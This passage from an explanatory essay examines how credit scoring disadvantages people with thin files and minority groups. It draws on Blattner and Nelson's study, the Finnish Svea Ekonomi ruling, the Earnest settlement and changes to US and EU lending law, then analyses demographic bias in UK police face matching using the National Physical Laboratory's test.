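Statisticians call this pull shrinkage, and it is not a mistake. Without it, a lender would put too much trust in anyone who had been lucky twice. The scores are also calibrated, because people with an estimate of 0.5 really do average 0.5, whatever the length of their records. But shrinkage still affects who gets a loan. If everything follows a bell curve, a strict lender with a threshold of 0.8 and a lenient one with a threshold of −0.8 would approve these shares of applicants:

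| Lender and applicants | 20 observations | 2 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lender, good borrowers (1.5 above the mean) | 89% | 26% |
| Strict lender, all applicants | 19% | 8% |
| Lenient lender, risky borrowers (1.5 below the mean) | 11% | 74% |
| Lenient lender, all applicants | 81% | 92% |

Both columns describe people with the same true creditworthiness. A thin file removes most of a good borrower's chance of getting a loan from a strict lender. It also helps risky borrowers get loans from lenient lenders, although a loan that ends in default may not benefit the borrower.

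Even if a scoring company does not apply this formula explicitly, a model trained to predict default learns to do much the same, because a short record contains little evidence that the applicant differs from the average. The choice of average also matters, particularly if the lender uses the average of the applicant's own group.

### Measuring the noise

Blattner and Nelson tested whether VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, is noisier for disadvantaged people. They combined the credit bureau TransUnion's files on 50 million anonymous Americans with property records and a marketing company's data. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the lowest-earning quarter of mortgage applicants as low-income.

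A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after they applied for a mortgage. This proxy is imperfect, since only 35% of people who got a mortgage and fell behind on it were also 90 days late on another debt.

By this measure, the score's AUC (its chance of ranking a defaulter below a non-defaulter) was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for lower-income applicants. Noise also flattened the relationship between score and default in the disadvantaged groups, so the same score could correspond to different default risks in different groups, even if scores were not systematically too high or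 too low for any group.

Aggregation bias could in principle explain these gaps. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 variables. The results for XGBoost were typical:

| Training method | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
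| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither remedy made a real difference. The same variables predicted default similarly in both groups, unlike in the earlier example of one line fitted to two groups with opposite slopes.

The records themselves explained more, since the score was less accurate for people with few accounts. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. By this broad definition, about 43% of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30% of other applicants. So did 69% of low-income applicants, compared with 33% of higher-income applicants.

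A short record was only part of the problem, however. Thin files without any late payments were about as common among minority applicants (14%) as among others (15%). But 24% of minority applicants had a thin file with a serious past default, compared with 11% of others. Scores poorly distinguish people who will default again from those who have recovered, even when the record is long.

Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by length, default history and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. Much of the rest came from people with no defaults on file, because a first default was harder to predict for those in disadvantaged groups. These applicants may have missed payments to lenders that do not report to the main bureaus, or their incomes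 may be more exposed to sudden shocks. A longer record would do little to help predict a default caused by a future layoff.

### What more precise scores would change

To estimate the effect of better data on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas in the year before an examination. Blattner and Nelson looked at these extra loans, which go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. About 6.9% of these minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others, so there was no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

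In the resulting model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. The pull towards the average was still much weaker than in the example with two observations. With the model's variances, a lender who relied on the score alone would keep

15.96 ÷ (15.96 + 2.46) ≈ 87%

of a minority applicant's distance from the average, compared with 98% for other applicants.

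Blattner and Nelson then calculated what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, with no change in anyone's true risk. The approval rate for minority applicants would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, which would close almost half of the gap with other applicants. The rate of mistaken rejections would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%, and the rate of mistaken approvals from 14.1% to 5.1%.

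Low-income applicants would gain far less. Their approval rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, to 36.5%, and mistaken rejections would increase from 6.2% to 8.6%. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision could cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, but for approvals this applies only to minority applicants. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the examinations had a less clear effect on lending to that group.

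These calculations cover a single round of lending. Over time the effect could be larger, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build the record that would help with the next application.

### Better models and separate thresholds

More advanced models can increase inequality even when they are more accurate. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from the newer methods. In theory, this could happen because a flexible model infers an applicant's race from other variables, or because it detects finer differences in risk that are unevenly spread between groups.

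The second can happen without any information about race. Suppose an old model gives 100 applicants the same 10% risk of default, and a lender approves anyone below 12%. A new model correctly splits them into 60 people with a risk of 5% and 40 with a risk of 17.5%. If the riskier group includes 14 of the 20 minority applicants and 26 of the 80 others, approvals fall from 100% to 30% for minority applicants and to about 68% for the others.

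Blattner and Nelson's results look more favourable to machine learning, but they use a different measure from Fuster and colleagues. Moving from logistic regression to XGBoost raised the AUC by about 0.05 for both minority and non-minority applicants. Fuster and colleagues counted borrowers as winners if the new model rated them as safer. AUC reflects only how well a model ranks applicants within a group, which can improve while many of them get worse scores. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* likewise reports that advanced models improve predictions for all groups without significantly reducing the disparities between them.

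Meursault and colleagues at the Philadelphia Fed tried changing the approval threshold instead of the credit score. They compared neighbourhoods with a median income below 80% of the surrounding area's with all other neighbourhoods. They assumed a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. Using the single most profitable threshold for everyone, this lender approved 91% of creditworthy people in the better-off neighbourhoods but only 85% in the poorer ones. A lower threshold for the poorer neighbourhoods raised the approval rate for creditworthy people there to 91%.

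The lower threshold also let in more people who went on to default. When Meursault and colleagues applied the method to later data, the share of residents of poorer areas who qualified and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who qualified and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. About five more residents qualified and repaid for each additional one who qualified and defaulted.

The paper puts the cost to the lender at about 0.6% of profits, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. By its own formula, the extra loans should have increased profits, by

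9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4

units for every 100 residents. The result depends heavily on the cost of a default. A typical prime credit card business may need six good accounts to make up for one that it writes off, and in that case the same loans would lose 1.2 units.

Meursault and colleagues found that a lender could more than recover the reported cost of separate thresholds by also adopting a better model. XGBoost with separate thresholds was more profitable than logistic regression with a single threshold, and the gap in approvals of creditworthy people fell from about 7 points to zero. In 2022 they considered it unclear whether US fair-lending law would allow separate thresholds, because a neighbourhood can be a proxy for race. The law did allow special programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A lower threshold does not make the scores more precise, so the lender still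 cannot tell which of the newly approved applicants will repay.

### Rent, bank accounts and other alternative data

Alternative data is information from outside the usual credit files, such as rent and utility payments or the movement of money through a bank account. In principle, it directly reduces the noise. Suppose a lender also sees 12 monthly rent payments for the good borrower with two observations and an expected score of 0.5. Rent may be a weaker guide to how someone handles a loan, so this example gives each payment a noise variance of 16 instead of 4. The 12 payments are then equivalent to three ordinary observations, for a total of five. The borrower's expected score rises to 0.83, and the chance of approval by the strict lender rises from 26% to 53%.

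Another of Blattner and Nelson's calculations suggests that extra information does help disadvantaged applicants. Mortgage lenders already consider more than the score, such as an applicant's debts relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If they had to use the score alone, mistaken rejections would rise from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. For everyone else, the increase would be less than one percentage point.

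But new data helps only if it adds information missing from the credit file. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans (small, expensive short-term loans that rarely appear in ordinary files), the accuracy gap between groups did not narrow. Earlier research they cite may explain why. It found that the average payday loan applicant was already behind on more than half of the balances in their ordinary file. Rent records could have the same weakness if tenants who lose their jobs miss rent and card payments in the same month.

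A rise in approvals would be weak evidence that alternative data works, since a lender can approve more people by lowering its threshold. A better test is whether the lender can approve more people at the same default rate. This is hard to test for people with short credit records, because the lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

Better information also hurts some borrowers. In the example, the same 12 rent payments would cut a risky borrower's chance of approval by the lenient lender from 74% to 47%. Some of these penalties might be undeserved, such as when a tenant withholds rent because the landlord has not repaired the heating, but the file shows only a missed payment.

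Letting people choose whether to share their rent records may not protect those who decline. Suppose 100 people with short credit records have an average creditworthiness of 0, and the 60 with the best rent records, who average 0.4, agree to share them. The other 40 must then average −0.6. A lender who notices this will lower all their scores, including those of people who live with relatives and pay no rent.

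Bank-account data also raises privacy concerns, since transactions can reveal an illness, a religious donation or a trade union subscription as well as whether someone pays bills on time. Meursault and colleagues warn that opaque models given data on social media use and shopping habits could use characteristics that the law forbids lenders to consider, without anyone intending it. People with long credit records can refuse to share such data with little effect on their chances of getting a loan, but for someone with a thin file, sharing it may be the only way to get one.

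## Loan decisions that judge applicants by a group's average

A lender who knows little about an applicant has to start from some average, and the choice of average can decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Shrinkage moves the scores of people with short credit records towards the average borrower's score. Suppose a lender uses the same formula but moves each score towards the average of the applicant's own group, and that two groups average 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall mean. Two applicants from different groups with identical records then get scores that differ by 0.1 if each record has 20 observations and by 0.4 if each has two. With no observations, the scores differ by 0.6, because each applicant's score is the group's average.

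A lender can know a group's average very precisely and still know little about any one member, and data on another million members won't help. A personal record with only two entries may also mislead, but it is about the applicant, and it becomes more reliable as entries are added.

### Insurance by class

Insurers have long judged people this way on purpose. A traditional car insurer sorts drivers into classes by characteristics such as age and sex, then charges everyone in a class its average loss plus the insurer's costs. Suppose each mile driven costs the insurer 5 cents in claims, and that men average 12,000 miles a year and women 8,000. Before the insurer's costs are added, men pay $600 and women $400, which exactly covers each class's losses. But a man who drives 4,000 miles pays $600 for expected claims of $200, while a woman who drives 16,000 miles pays $400 for expected claims of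 $800.

The National Organization for Women made much the same point when it challenged car insurers in Pennsylvania in 1986, arguing that pricing by sex overcharged people who drove little. Krippner (2024), in *Gendered Market Devices*, describes American insurance as the last market in which companies could openly and legally discriminate by sex, long after bans in employment, housing and credit. Insurers in the European Union had to stop pricing by sex in 2012, after a court ruling.

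A points-based credit score works differently, because two people with the same total may have nothing else in common. But the points can come from group averages, as they did in a Finnish case.

### A refusal in Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit from the finance company Svea Ekonomi. He had no payment defaults in Svea's records or in the credit register, but Svea refused him without asking about his income or finances. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the scoring system awarded points based on the percentage of people with poor credit records in each of several groups. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

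Such a method can also count the same difference twice. Suppose 12% of men and 6% of women have poor credit records wherever they live, and men make up 60% of rural residents but 45% of city residents. Poor records are then more common in rural areas (9.6%) than in cities (8.7%), but only because a larger share of rural residents are men. A scoring system that calculates each group's rate separately would take points from a rural man for being a man and again for living in a rural area.

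The man complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018, a date given in EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. It found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000 that Svea would have to pay only if it did not comply. The tribunal accepted that lenders have good reason to check creditworthiness. But it held that this means looking at the individual's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and that a lender cannot rely solely on a model of how other people behave. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, and a 2020 notice from the Finnish financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), describe how it treated each characteristic:

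| Characteristic | Effect on the score | Tribunal's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men got fewer points than women | Never acceptable |
| First language | Finnish speakers got fewer points than Swedish speakers | Especially objectionable, because it divides people on ethnic lines |
| Age | His age counted against him | Acceptable mainly for young applicants |
| District | His rural area counted against him | Svea had not shown that it indicated one resident's ability to repay |

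Svea's country manager told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, that the company had made an overall individual assessment, that other lenders used similar scoring, and that nobody else could set its criteria. The first claim is hard to believe because Svea had not looked at the man's income. Svea said it would appeal but never did, so the ruling is final.

Finnish is the first language of most people in Finland, while only about one in twenty grew up speaking Swedish. The applicant therefore lost points for belonging to the majority. People whose first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish were also at a disadvantage. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Ombudsman at the time, Kirsi Pimiä, concluded that "anybody can be discriminated against". The case differs from that of a lung test or an oximeter, where the norm came from people unlike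 the patient. Svea's averages came from large groups to which the man did belong, and they may well have been accurate, so a larger or more representative sample would not have helped him.

### A college's default rate in Massachusetts

Earnest, an American student lender, refinances student loans by replacing a borrower's existing loans with a new one. In July 2025 it settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. It also denied breaking any law.

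According to the Attorney General, Earnest's refinancing model was at first a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Each applicant received a subscore based on that rate, and it counted towards the total score that helped to determine approval and interest rate. The Attorney General alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants, but the settlement gives no figure for the difference.

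A college's default rate is a poor guide to whether many refinancing applicants will repay. It includes students who dropped out as well as those who graduated, and it doesn't reflect what the applicant has earned or repaid since leaving. A nurse who has made every payment for six years would get the same college subscore as a classmate who has missed several.

The refinancing model stopped using the rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement, but the rate may have continued to influence lending decisions. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained to copy old decisions can learn to mark down the same people through other inputs, even after the original input is removed.

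Applicants may also have had no way of knowing that their college counted against them. When Earnest employees turned someone down, they had to choose the official reason from a menu, and some versions of that menu left out educational variables. The Attorney General alleged that employees picked another reason when the real one was missing.

Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder), before assessing their ability to repay. The Attorney General alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin. It is an extreme form of judging by group, because even excellent finances could not change the result.

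Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using college default rates, school rankings and the green-card rule. It must test its models and automatic rejection rules for discrimination every year, give accurate reasons for refusals, and report to the Attorney General for several years. It also must not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

### Accuracy and personal conduct

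Economists call judging people by their group's average *statistical discrimination*. It differs from prejudice because the lender doesn't dislike the group and only wants to predict repayment.

Lenders have a reasonable argument for judging applicants by their group's average, because ignoring a true difference between groups can hurt the safer one. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, 8% of the men and 4% of the women would default, and the lender knows nothing else about them. A lender who ignores sex has to treat everyone as a 6% risk. If it can afford to lend only at a risk of 5% or less, it lends to nobody, including the women it could have served at a profit. If it can afford a 6% risk, the women pay for some of the men's defaults. The argument is strongest for small online purchases, for which detailed checks are difficult, as Sargeant and Magnusson note.

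But the average predicts very little about individuals. In this example, 92% of the men the lender marks down would have repaid. A score based on sex alone would have an AUC of about 0.59, not much better than guessing, compared with more than 0.8 for the commercial score that Blattner and Nelson tested. Better information has also become easier to get in Finland. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) reports that every lender it examined now uses a national register with data on people's incomes and existing loans. Because lenders can look up an applicant's income there, they can hardly claim to need the applicant's first language to assess a loan.

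Every prediction about a person generalises from other people. A missed payment lowers someone's score because other people who missed payments went on to default more often, and a spotless record counts in their favour only because others with spotless records usually repaid. The Finnish tribunal's own list of acceptable information includes whether a job is permanent or temporary, which matters only because of what tends to happen to people in temporary jobs. The main argument against judging applicants by a group's average is that people deserve to be judged on their own conduct. No lender could do this if it were taken literally, so the objection can't be to generalising as such.

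The difference might instead be that people can control whether they pay a bill but not their age or first language. This explains some of our intuitions, but many missed payments follow an illness or layoff that the borrower didn't choose. Another possibility is that a fair input must be relevant to repayment. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a postcode, which is a sensible input for flood insurance because it indicates flood risk, but not for a university application. By this test, a lender could use income but not hair length. Yet the law also forbids some accurate and relevant distinctions. The ban on pricing insurance by sex did not depend on showing that men and women have the same risks, because it is a decision about who should bear the cost of any difference.

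I think the most defensible version of the claim is more modest.

A lender may start from a group's average, but an applicant's own record must be able to outweigh it. FIN-FSA takes roughly this position, since it allows lenders to supplement verified information about income and finances with statistical comparisons to similar borrowers. Svea's applicant had a clean record, but it could not outweigh the group average, and the green-card rule was even stricter.

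Sargeant and Magnusson propose a test that separates true differences in risk from a model's mistakes. They define a person's estimation error ε as the model's probability of default minus the true probability. Among people with the same legitimate characteristics, such as income and debts, the average error should not depend on the protected group:

E[ε | group, legitimate characteristics] = E[ε | legitimate characteristics]

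Suppose a Finnish speaker and a Swedish speaker with the same finances both have a true default risk of 5%, but the model gives them 7% and 4%. If those errors are typical of their groups, the model fails the condition. Nobody can observe true risk, only whether someone defaults. Sargeant and Magnusson accept that the true model is never known, so their condition is more useful for framing the legal question than as a test a lender can simply run.

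### Neutral rules and less discriminatory models

Unlike Svea, which used sex and language openly, Earnest used a college variable that did not mention race. The Attorney General therefore relied on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a neutral rule can be discriminatory if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, if a lender deducts points from anyone whose college has a default rate above 10%, and 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants went to such colleges, Black applicants are three times as likely to lose points. The lender can defend the rule by showing it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence weakens if another rule would serve that need about as well with less harm.

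This gives lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. Such models often exist because the inputs to a credit model overlap. If a developer removes the college's default rate, income and payment history may supply most of the same information. To search for these models, the developer trains many versions with different inputs and settings, then compares their accuracy and approval rates by group. Suppose the most accurate version has an AUC of 0.850 and approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Another has an AUC of 0.848 and approves 59% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants. A lender that knew about this alternative would struggle to explain why it needed the most accurate version.

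When a developer searches several hundred versions of a model for the one with the smallest gap between groups, that version's result may be partly due to chance, so the developer needs to test it again on new applicants. No formula settles how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow the gap. Outside mortgages, American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race, so to measure the gap they have to infer race from names and addresses. Sargeant and Magnusson add that a less discriminatory algorithm should not distract from other options, including not using an algorithm at all.

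### American rules since 2026

The legal pressure to run such searches has weakened. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the test, and it published the final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it followed other steps by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending enforcement.

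The CFPB holds that the Act forbids intentional discrimination but does not authorise claims based on effects alone. A lender that scored men below women, as Svea did, would still break American law. A lender that used a college's default rate would probably be safe under the revised regulation, unless someone could show it intended to disadvantage a protected group.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special credit programmes for groups that have trouble getting loans. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act,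 according to the same article. Mortgage applicants may therefore still be able to bring these claims, unlike people seeking student loans or credit cards.

State law offers another route, but a less secure one than before. The Massachusetts Attorney General settled with Earnest under the state's consumer protection law, without a lawsuit. Several of the allegations were that Earnest had broken state law by breaking the federal Act. A state that brought a similar case about lending after July 2026 would have to argue that the CFPB has misread the Act, or that the practice was unfair regardless of federal law.

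Lenders are subject to the revised regulation for now, but opponents have challenged the rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, test credit models for bias, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments there will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

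### European law

European lenders face tighter rules. EU law prohibits discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in services such as credit. It also prohibits *indirect discrimination*, the European counterpart of disparate impact, unless the lender's practice is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Finnish law adds age, language and other personal characteristics, so a court in another member state might not decide a case about a scorecard like Svea's the same way. British law has similar principles but, as Sargeant and Magnusson note, lets financial companies use age to price risk.

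EU data protection law also restricts decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The restrictions can therefore apply to a bureau even when a bank makes the final choice. According to the EDPB, the EU's data protection board, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea to change how it processed data for credit assessments and to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained.

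Under consumer credit rules that took effect in November 2026, lenders in Finland must verify the information they use, promptly tell applicants when they are rejected and, as a rule, give written reasons on request. The underlying EU directive also lets people ask for a human to review an automated credit assessment, and excludes social network data from credit assessments. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, which means they require human oversight and checks for bias.

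How much these laws protect applicants depends on whether lenders check their own models. In its 2025 review, seven years after the Svea ruling, FIN-FSA found from lenders' own answers that some had never assessed whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law.

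## Face matching in the UK Police National Database

All UK police forces share the Police National Database (PND), which holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detain someone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test, forces search these photographs about 25,000 times a month. The people in them usually don't know when police compare them with a suspect. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that police never charged many of the people photographed with a crime.

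### How a search works

A search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of someone the police want to identify. It may come from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media. The stored custody photographs form the *gallery*. The software converts each face into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. It compares the probe image's list with every list in the gallery and gives each pair a *similarity score*.

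The highest-scoring photographs make up the *candidate list*. The police can limit the list's length and set a threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on it. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

If the wanted person is not in the gallery, any candidate above the threshold is a false match. The false positive rate is the share of such searches that return at least one. It depends heavily on the size of the gallery. Suppose two different people have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance of at least one false match among N photographs is

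1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

This is about 16% for 180,000 photographs. With 19 million it is a near certainty, and the average search would produce 19 false matches.

### Earlier tests

Concern about bias in face software grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Matching faces is a different task, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 matching algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rates were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which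 suggests that error rates depend heavily on whose faces the developers used for training.

NIST still tests new algorithms, and better overall accuracy has not removed the differences between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists publication on the best-performing system as of March 2025. Its false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups, and the error could still be rare in both. If the rate for the men were one in a million comparisons, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800. But a search of the PND involves millions of comparisons, so even a rate that low could matter.

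### The National Physical Laboratory test

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the PND. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran the test and described it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It reused photographs from a 2022 evaluation of another company's software, showing 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery contained about 180,000 photographs, nearly all from the Metropolitan Police's custody records, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

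With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.91% of the searches for people who were in the gallery. But without a threshold the software also returns candidates for people who are not there, and all of them are wrong. A threshold removes many of these false matches, though far more for some groups than for others:

| Threshold | People in the gallery found | False positive rate, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
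|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. It was also higher for people under 42 than for older people, whose rate was 0.1%. The ratio of over 100 between Black and White subjects at this threshold is imprecise because the standard error of the White rate was as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from a single false match. The tenfold difference at 0.75 is more reliable.

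At 0.9 the software produced no false positives, but it missed more of the people it should have found. It identified 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black subjects. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83.0%.

A false positive rate of 9.9% can mean nearly half of the candidate lists contain only wrong people. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and 100 of the women are in the gallery. The software finds about 99 of those 100 and returns false matches for about 89 of the other 900. For White women, the same calculation gives about 99 correct results and one false match.

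### Why one threshold has such different effects

False matches come from the extreme high end of the scores, where a small difference between two groups' average scores can greatly change the number of false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and average 0.30 in one group and 0.35 in another. A threshold of 0.8 is 5 standard deviations above the first average and 4.5 above the second. The chance that two strangers score above it is about 1 in 3.5 million in the first group and 1 in 290,000 in the second. If the gallery contains 30,000 people from each group, and we count only matches within a group, the false positive rates are 0.9% and 9.7%.

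Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts these rates to about 0.003% and 0.06%. The second group's rate is now about 19 times the first group's, up from 11 times, but false matches are rare in both. The NPL likewise found that a higher threshold reduced false matches for everyone but increased the relative imbalance between groups.

One possible reason for higher scores between strangers in a group is that the training photographs included few people from that group, so the software was poorly trained to tell its members apart. The NPL measured the differences between groups but did not investigate their causes. A norm based on the majority could hide these differences. At a setting of 0.8, white men had no false positives and the software found 98.8% of those in the gallery, so a supplier that tested only white men would have thought the setting excellent.

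Changing the threshold would also help some groups more than others. Asian subjects' photographs scored relatively high against both strangers' photographs and other photographs of themselves. Their results at 0.85 were about as good as White subjects' results at 0.8, so a separate threshold would make the two groups' results similar. Black men had more false positives than White men at 0.7 (26.8% compared with 8.4%) and more missed matches at 0.9. Changing their threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the software itself has to improve.

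### Whom a false match harms, and whom police search for

When a search goes wrong, the harm falls on someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect. The person in the probe image is rarely harmed, because the police still don't know who that person is. The two usually belong to the same group, so a group's risk depends both on how easily the software confuses its members and on how often police search for people who look like them.

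The NPL separated these two causes by recalculating its results for different mixes of probe images. The table uses the NPL's percentages to show about how many of 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery would return a false top candidate at a threshold of 0.7.

| Mix of probe images | All | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
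| Equal numbers from each group | 340 | 126 | 41 | 68 | 65 | 27 | 14 |
| Same mix as the census | 150 | 23 | 8 | 26 | 23 | 50 | 24 |
| Same mix as arrests | 130 | 12 | 21 | 5 | 35 | 18 | 38 |

Black people make up about 4% of the probe images in the census mix and 10% in the arrest mix. Switching to the arrest mix raises the number of Black men falsely matched from about 8 to 21. The software is the same in both rows, so the whole increase comes from the change in who is searched for. The number of Black women falsely matched falls, because police arrest far more men than women.

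The software adds a separate inequality. When the probe images reflect the demographic mix of arrests, Black men account for 9% of the probe images but 16% of the false candidates, and Black women account for 1% of the probe images but 9% of the false candidates. White men account for 69% of the probe images and 29% of the false candidates.

At this threshold, algorithmic bias has a larger effect on Black people as a whole than the mix of probe images does, although according to the NPL the mix can have the larger effect. With the arrest mix, Black people make up 10% of the people searched for and 25% of the false candidates. With the census mix, they would still make up 20% of the false candidates.

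The test gallery was balanced, unlike the real one. If the PND's photographs follow the pattern of arrests, almost 70% of them show White men. A search for a White man then compares his face with many more similar ones, and may produce more false candidates than the test suggests. But those false candidates are spread over many more people, so a Black woman in the gallery could still be more likely to be wrongly matched in a search for another Black woman than a White man is in a search for another White man.

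Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would not correct an unequal choice of whom to search for. In officer-initiated checks, an officer photographs someone and searches for a match immediately. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers selected for these checks in South Wales in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population. The figures do not show why officers chose them. After a false match, the person photographed may have to prove their identity on the spot.

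### A higher threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that an NPL review alerted police chiefs to the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public learned of it. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than among men. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) responded to the review by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

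Whether the higher threshold was a mistake depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. Suppose it found 92% of the people who were in the gallery, as in the NPL's test at 0.9, and produced no false matches. Since 14% of searches returned a potential match at that threshold, about 15% would have been for someone in the gallery. At the old setting, 56% of searches returned a potential match, so almost three-quarters of those results would have been false.

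But real probe images are often much worse than the sharp photographs in the NPL's test, and blur lowers the scores of correct matches. If the higher threshold found only half of the wanted people who were in the gallery, then the wanted person was in the gallery in 28% of searches, and about half of the old results were correct. In that case the police lost half of their correct leads, perhaps including some that pointed to violent offenders. The figures reported from the NPCC's documents count potential matches, not correct ones, so they cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

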